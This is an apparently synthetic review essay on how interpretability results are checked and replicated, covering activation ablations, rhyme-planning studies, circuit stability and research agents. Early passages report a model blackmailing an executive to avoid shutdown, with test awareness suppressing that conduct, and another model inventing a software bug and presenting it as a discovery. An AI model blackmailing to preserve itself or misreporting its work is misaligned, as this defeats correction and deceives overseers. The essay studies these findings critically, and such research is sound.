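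### The blackmail test in 2026

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the same model with a new method from Anthropic. Their Jacobian lens finds a direction at each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "fake" makes the model more likely to write "fake", either immediately or later. Leaving aside some rescaling, the lens scores each token as

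token scores = W × J × activation

where J is the average effect of a small change at that layer on the model's final layer, at the same position and later ones, and W is the table that turns the final layer into scores for tokens. The researchers average over 1,000 texts so that J reflects what an activation usually does, not what it does in one context.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, words such as "leverage" and "threat" scored highly, as did "fake" and "fictional". They then ablated the directions for 28 words and fragments related to artificial situations, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock".

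They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the ablation. With the ablation, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs (7 per cent). In most of the other ablated runs, the model still declined on ethical grounds.

The method itself partly explains the fall from 71 to 3 per cent, because these directions are the ones that make the model write such words. The rise in blackmail is more informative, but the researchers compare it only with unmodified runs. A matched control would ablate the directions for 28 unrelated words with similar scores. Gurnee and colleagues use this kind of control elsewhere in the paper. When they suppress the direction for a country the model is supposed to avoid naming, they also test suppressing another country's direction by the same amount,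 which has a significantly smaller effect.

They also chose the 28 words using scores on the same six prompts they used for the test, so they did not check the result on held-out prompts. A simple baseline would forbid the model from writing those words without changing its activations. If blackmail rose just as much, the model's writing about the test would explain the result better than silent recognition of it.

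The same paper includes cases with less evidence and with more.

| Case | Claim | Comparison | Intervention | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, Sonnet 4.5 | Test-related directions help to prevent blackmail | Unmodified runs | Ablating 28 words | No held-out prompts |
| Invented software bug, Opus 4.6 | The model represents deception before writing anything deceptive | None | None | None |
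| Honesty training, Haiku 4.5 | The training works through ethics-related directions | The model before training | Ablating up to 176 words in both versions | Two benchmarks |

In the second case, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word "panic" scored highly as the model changed its plan, and "fake" scored highly as it wrote "add". The readout is a useful lead, but without an intervention it doesn't show that these activations influenced the decision. The researchers also chose this example from a much larger audit.

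The honesty case has a better control, because the ablation was also tested on the original model. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task, and then tested it without interruptions. On reports about invented bugs, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the ethics-related words raised it to 0.22 but left the original model at 0.25, so the ablation doesn't make every model less honest. On a second benchmark, a similar ablation raised the trained model's score by 0.18 and the original's by 0.10, so more than half of the trained model's increase could be general damage.

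The researchers also gave the lens to an AI agent that had to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. In four of the six, the agent did about as well with the lens as with a tool that describes activations in sentences. That tool had an advantage because the correct answers came from earlier work that used it. The agent had some tool for reading activations in every reported condition, so the comparison doesn't show how many claims it could have judged correctly from the transcripts alone.

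### Which results can outsiders check?

In all three main investigations, an intervention changed the conclusion. For Gemini, the prompt changes supported an explanation that its reasoning had only suggested. For Sonnet 4.5, steering showed that an apparently perfect result, zero misbehaviour without steering, depended partly on test-related directions. The comparison with random features made it hard to attribute the steering result to general damage. The 2026 blackmail result supports a similar conclusion but lacks the comparison with random features.

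The Gemini study is the easiest for outsiders to check. Palisade has shared its code, and anyone with ordinary access to a model can try different prompts while the company still offers that model. Ordinary access also allowed Rajamanoharan and Nanda to test OpenAI's closed models. Outsiders may still be unable to repeat the analysis of a model's reasoning if the company doesn't release the full reasoning.

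Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the steering or ablation on Claude without access to its activations, so they have to rely on the company's choice of steering strength and its decisions about which responses were too garbled to count. They can test the method on other models, but this doesn't test the claims about Claude. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project with models trained to behave differently during evaluations, and Neuronpedia, a public website, shows the Jacobian lens applied to open models.

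Anthropic invited comments on the 2026 paper from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that the paper changed during several rounds of discussion, partly in response to their questions, and they mark the findings they received after their first draft. Outsiders could also request missing controls in this way. For the blackmail test, they could choose 28 unrelated words and publish a prediction in advance, and Anthropic could run the ablation without releasing the model.

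## Replication by people and by AI agents

When researchers say that a finding "replicates", they may mean that the same code gave the same numbers, that new data gave a similar result, or that the finding also holds in another model. A finding can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. Outsiders have to test findings about Claude on an open model, which is the third kind of check.

| Check | What changes | What a failure suggests |
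|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same code | Nothing, or only the machine and software versions | A missing setting, a software difference or a reporting mistake |
| Repeating the study | The random seeds and the data | The result depended on one particular sample |
| Testing the claim on other models | The network, and often the tools for reading it | The claim covers fewer models than its wording implies, or the method did not carry over |

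A rerun can fail to reproduce the original numbers. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that one headline probability fell from 0.777 to 0.687 on identical weights because the software that runs the model had changed. A successful rerun, meanwhile, repeats any mistake in the code. Jacopin's earlier code read activations from the wrong point in each layer, so three rhyme features appeared active at a position where their true values were exactly zero. Jacopin found the mistake by checking which reading point let the features reconstruct the layer's output, as they were trained to do.

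Huang's study of copying heads included the other two checks, a larger run with new prompts and a repeat on DistilGPT2. The two checks produced different results on specificity.

### Drawing the same circuit a hundred times

The circuit that a search method finds depends on the prompts the researcher happened to use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this dependence for three tasks (indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of years) on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

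To imitate new samples of data, they used the bootstrap. They drew prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size, and they did this 100 times. Each new set leaves out about 37 per cent of the original prompts. They ran the whole search on each one and compared every pair of circuits:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

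If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 80, their overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. In other runs, Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts, drew new ones, changed how strongly they corrupted the input, or changed the search settings.

Researchers found instability at every stage of circuit discovery. The effect of patching a single connection varies a lot between prompts for the same task, even when it is computed exactly, which was practical only for the indirect-object identification task on GPT-2 small. Fast approximations such as edge attribution patching (EAP) add more noise. The search then averages these scores and keeps the connections above some cut-off, so a small difference in an average can determine whether a connection is included.

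Suppose, for example, that one connection has a true average effect of 0.020 and another 0.015, and that both effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 100 prompts, each measured average has a standard error of 0.10/√100, or 0.01. If the two effects vary independently, the weaker connection will have the higher measured average in more than a third of samples. When the cut-off falls between the two measured averages, the published circuit includes only the connection that happened to score higher in that sample.

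The resulting circuits were highly unstable under nearly every change the researchers made. When they varied several choices at once for the task about years, they found many different circuits in GPT-2 small, and no method consistently kept the circuits similar.

Some of these circuits could still be right, because the overlap score counts a trivial connection as heavily as an essential one, and redundant pathways can give different circuits that both work. Méloux and colleagues therefore also recorded how often each circuit's answer differed from the model's. More prompts would reduce the sampling noise, but they wouldn't help if the model uses different connections for different prompts, since the average circuit might then not match what the model does on any of them. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and publish how stable the result is. Readers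 could then distinguish a connection that appears in 98 of 100 circuits from one that appears in 40.

### Splitting the rhyme claim

An instructive recent attempt to test a claim on other models concerns poetry. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers studied it with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features predict what the MLPs in one layer and all later layers will add to the residual stream. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing both and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word only when the researchers did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for another word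 made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time.

Jacopin split this result into claims that can fail separately:

- Steering changes the rhyme at one position only.
- That position is the line break, several words before the rhyme.
- Features for the planned word are active at the line break.

The first claim is weak evidence of planning on its own. A model that improvises, choosing the rhyme only at the end of the line, could also have a single effective position, just before the rhyme. The other two claims rule out improvisation.

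Jacopin tested four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In one poem, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about", added a feature for "around", and measured the probability that "around" came next. Jacopin tried every position in the poem and eight steering strengths.

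In all seven combinations, steering worked at exactly one position. In six, this was the last token of the prompt, just before the word the model was about to write. In the seventh, it was one token earlier. Steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairings of a poem with an added feature and found a detectable effect in 247, which peaked at the last token every time.

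### A 157-fold increase that changed nothing

The size of the effect differed enormously between combinations. The table gives four of them, each at its best position and strength.

| Model | Probability of the added word before steering | After steering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.00000005 | 0.48 | about 10 million |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000001 | 0.85 | about 800,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, smaller transcoder | 0.0000003 | 0.009 | about 34,000 |
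| Qwen3-0.6B, larger transcoder | 0.00000003 | 0.0000045 | 157 |

Even with a ratio of 157, the word would still appear only about once in 220,000 attempts, so nobody reading the model's poems would notice a difference. Jacopin therefore counted an effect as a change in behaviour only if the probability reached 0.1, which happened in two of the seven combinations. The advice to report the starting and final probabilities along with any ratio also applies to the original study, which gave no baseline.

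The size of the effect depended more on the transcoder and the chosen feature than on the model. With the smaller Qwen3 transcoder, swapping one added feature for another raised the ratio from 3.5 to almost 34,000. Someone who tried only one of these features would have reached a very different conclusion about the model depending on which one they tried.

### What random directions showed about the location

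A reviewer of an earlier version objected to the whole design because a feature added at the last token can affect the output directly, while one added earlier has to pass through attention first. The peak might therefore show where any intervention has the most effect, rather than where the model chooses a rhyme.

Jacopin tested this with matched controls, replacing the added feature with ten random features from the same layer and then with ten random directions of the same length. The random features also tended to have their greatest effect at the last token, where each promoted its own associated word. This happened in 10 of 10 draws on Gemma, 9 of 10 on Llama and 6 of 10 on Qwen3, so the location of the peak does not depend entirely on which feature is added.

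The rhyme feature produced a much higher peak than the random features on Gemma and Llama. On Gemma, the best random feature raised the probability of its own word to 0.0000036, compared with 0.48 for the rhyme feature. On Llama, the figures were 0.0029 and 0.85. On Qwen3, they were 0.0023 and 0.009, and Jacopin considered that gap too small to treat the result as specific to the rhyme feature. Without the random features for comparison, the single peak could have been mistaken for a partial replication of the planning result.

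### Giving the model a line to plan

When a prompt stops one word before the rhyme, the model has little to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a second experiment in which the prompt ended at the line break and the model had to write the whole last line. This produced 8,640 lines across models and conditions.

Steering at the line break strongly affected the first word of the next line instead of the rhyme. With one Gemma transcoder, 703 out of 720 lines began with "around", but the rhyme hardly changed. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

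Jacopin's preregistered score seemed to show a small success, with lines ending in the new rhyme rising from 21 to 38 out of 720. But the score counted lines that began with "around" and repeated it at the end. Among lines that didn't contain "around", the number with the new rhyme fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin chose this stricter count after seeing the data and labels it exploratory. Any steering study has the same problem if the added word can satisfy the score by itself.

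All these experiments relied on transcoder features, so a failure could mean that Jacopin had picked the wrong features. A final experiment used activation patching instead. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. Copying the entire stream at the line break from one poem to the other, at every layer, produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching (p = 0.12). The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4 per cent. It covers only Gemma, because Llama rhymed too rarely on poems of this form. The patching also leaves the last word of the third line untouched, so the experiment would miss a plan stored at that position.

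### Why the original claim survives

Jacopin describes the second and third claims as "not recovered" and avoids saying "refuted". This is the right reading, for several reasons.

Jacopin estimates that the models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also rhyme poorly, so they may not plan their rhymes. Their rhyme rate was zero without example lines to set the pattern, and at best 78 per cent with them.

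The two studies also found their features in opposite ways. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced which features had led to it. Jacopin had no tool to do this with the open transcoders, and instead searched for features whose output directions favour rhyming words. That search tends to find features that make the model say a word immediately, and it can miss features that represent a word for later use. The features that Jacopin suppressed weren't active at the position where steering worked, so none of the seven combinations tested the effect of suppressing an active plan. The patching experiment partly makes up for this, but only on one model.

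In the original study, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. They did not publish a steering strength, so Jacopin had to search for one, and the best value ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the combination.

Jacopin established a limit on how far the claim extends. In these small models, with these tools, steering changes the rhyme when applied next to the output but not at the line break. Anyone claiming that "language models plan their rhymes" would need to specify which models.

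### Does planning appear with size?

If planning requires a larger model, it should emerge somewhere between Jacopin's models and Claude. Hanna and Ameisen looked for it in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They count a model as planning only if some internal representation both causes a later word and shapes the text leading up to that word to fit it. Predicting the later word from activations isn't enough, since a probe could do that for a model that always writes the same thing.

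The simplest task requires the model to plan one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that will write "accountant" has to write "an" first. All the models did well on sentences that needed "a", the more common article. On sentences that needed "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

The larger models had features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching off such features made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five corrected many of the errors, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, while multiplying random features did not help. Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" feature favours "an" directly. When they froze all the other features, most of the effect disappeared, so it must pass through intermediate features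 that promote the article.

Hanna and Ameisen found good evidence of planning over a very short distance. When writing rhyming couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom planned far ahead, and the study did not find them shaping the line to fit the rhyme. Jacopin cites the study as reproducing rhyme planning on Qwen3, which overstates its findings.

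The two studies are reasonably consistent, since Jacopin's models are all smaller than those in which Hanna and Ameisen found the beginnings of a planning mechanism. Neither study found the full pattern reported for Claude. Size is the most obvious explanation, though differences in training and in the transcoder used to study Claude could also contribute.

Using the same settings on different models can amount to running different tests. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposed simpler ways to measure planning, including steering with the difference between average activations. Jacopin repeated the steering on 3 of the paper's 23 models. On Llama 3.2 3B, it cut the share of rhyming lines from 60 to 30 per cent, matching the original result, but on Gemma 2 2B it could raise the share by 20 points. The steering direction was ten times as long on Gemma, so the same multiplier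 made a much larger edit. The disagreement remained when the edits were matched in size, so the models also seem to respond differently.

### Keeping track of replications

A reader who finds the original poetry result may never come across these later tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later showed that both were partly right, and that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared directly.

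Lan and colleagues note that many replications, failed attempts and small corrections exist only in blog posts, chat servers and private messages. They propose a public platform that would attach this material to the original claims and record which evidence each claim depends on. The platform would need enough people willing to do the checking, which is slow work. Several groups have therefore begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can propose a hypothesis, write and run an experiment, and revise the hypothesis based on the result.

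### Published explanations as an answer key

The natural way to test such an agent is to see whether it reaches human researchers' published conclusions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in March with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of circuits from six earlier analyses and asked what each component does. The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts, and it used about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched the agent's explanations to the published ones.

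The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but so did a much simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one go. By this measure, designing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage.

Haklay and colleagues then examined the measure itself and found that some of the published answers were doubtful. One study had labelled a head in Pythia-160M as a "previous token" head, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately would have lost marks for it.

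Recall was a more serious problem. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without letting it run anything, it listed the heads by number and gave their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. The agent's recall would have been easy to miss, because it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. It also made mistakes, so errors in an answer are not evidence that a model worked it out rather than recalled it.

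To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results it received:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

An agent working from memory alone should do equally well at every α. Accuracy fell sharply once α passed 0.7, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. At lower values accuracy barely fell, either because the agent may have been filling gaps from memory or because the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise.

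They also tried a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping should put interchangeable heads together. They scored how well each grouping did this on a scale from −1 to 1. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The score can show that heads belong together, but it doesn't test whether the agent described their job correctly.

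### Right answers without experiments

Circuits planted in a model on purpose have a known correct explanation, and agents can't recall that explanation from training data if nobody has published it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested an agent called HyVE on 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components in total, leaving out the indirect object circuits. HyVE observes a component, forms a hypothesis, and tests it by intervening, with up to three attempts. They ran it with four language models.

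| Model running the agent | Correct role category | Quality of role description (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Of the 163 components, 72 belonged to the most common of the five role categories, so always choosing that category would be right 44 per cent of the time. The agents beat that baseline, but their written descriptions were much less reliable than their choice of category.

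The agents had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them. In a sample that people checked by hand, the three stronger models' hypotheses almost always fitted what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests more often left part of the hypothesis unchecked.

An agent can also get the right answer without testing it properly. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without the prescribed steps. It matched HyVE's score for describing the task but intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading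 the model. The record of experiments therefore matters as much as the final answer to someone who needs a causal explanation.

Success on planted circuits also didn't predict success on a natural one. Khan and colleagues tested three of the models on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, which was published after the models' stated training cut-offs. Claude described 8 of the 10 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini, which had described planted circuits best, got 1 right and 7 wrong, often because it assumed that components whose activations indicated the answer also caused it. This is only one circuit, but confusing decodability with an intervention effect is a familiar mistake.

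### Sixteen papers without the papers

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a more ambitious system that chooses its own hypotheses and carries out whole studies. It uses a database of about 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a library of 32 interpretability methods.

To test how reliably the system runs experiments, the researchers gave it only the main claim from each of 16 recent papers. The system had to design its own test of each claim, without access to the paper or its code. Three human experts then scored the work.

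| What the experts scored | Mechanist's average score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Experimental design | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% |

These scores were 9 to 13 points above Claude Code's and 31 to 38 points above those of AI Scientist, an earlier research agent. Some of the differences were substantial. In one study, for example, Mechanist tuned the steering strength on held-out data, while Claude Code used a fixed value.

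These figures measure how well the system worked, not how many of the 16 claims were replicated. A careful experiment could score well whether it confirmed or contradicted the paper. The published result still affects the score, because one criterion is whether the conclusion agrees with the original or gives a plausible reason for differing.

Hiding the papers from the agent doesn't rule out recall. Its language model may have been trained on them, and a database of 13,000 studies may include work that discusses them. Giving the agent the claim also tells it what to find. A harder test would add a null baseline for replication by mixing in equally plausible false claims and counting how many the agent rejects.

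When an agent discovers something new, it has no published answer to recall, so people have to check the finding in the usual ways. In one of Mechanist's studies, a model became less safe after training on apparently safe laboratory advice written by an unsafe "teacher" model. It gave unsafe answers 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 18.3 per cent after training on advice from a normal teacher. The teacher is Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix. The standard version of this experiment starts teacher and student from the same model, so anyone repeating it would need to know which teacher is correct.

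Another study tests attention heads in Pythia-1B that are supposed to separate the model's own knowledge from other people's beliefs. The model reads that someone holds a false belief, then answers a question about either the facts or the belief. Removing three heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78 to 21 per cent and raised accuracy on the belief to 100 per cent, while removing random heads changed little. Wang, Fang and colleagues conclude that these heads handle the model's own beliefs. But a model that had only become worse at recalling facts would also fall back on the answer in the prompt and score the same way. Removing the same heads and asking factual questions without mentioning anyone's belief would help distinguish these explanations.
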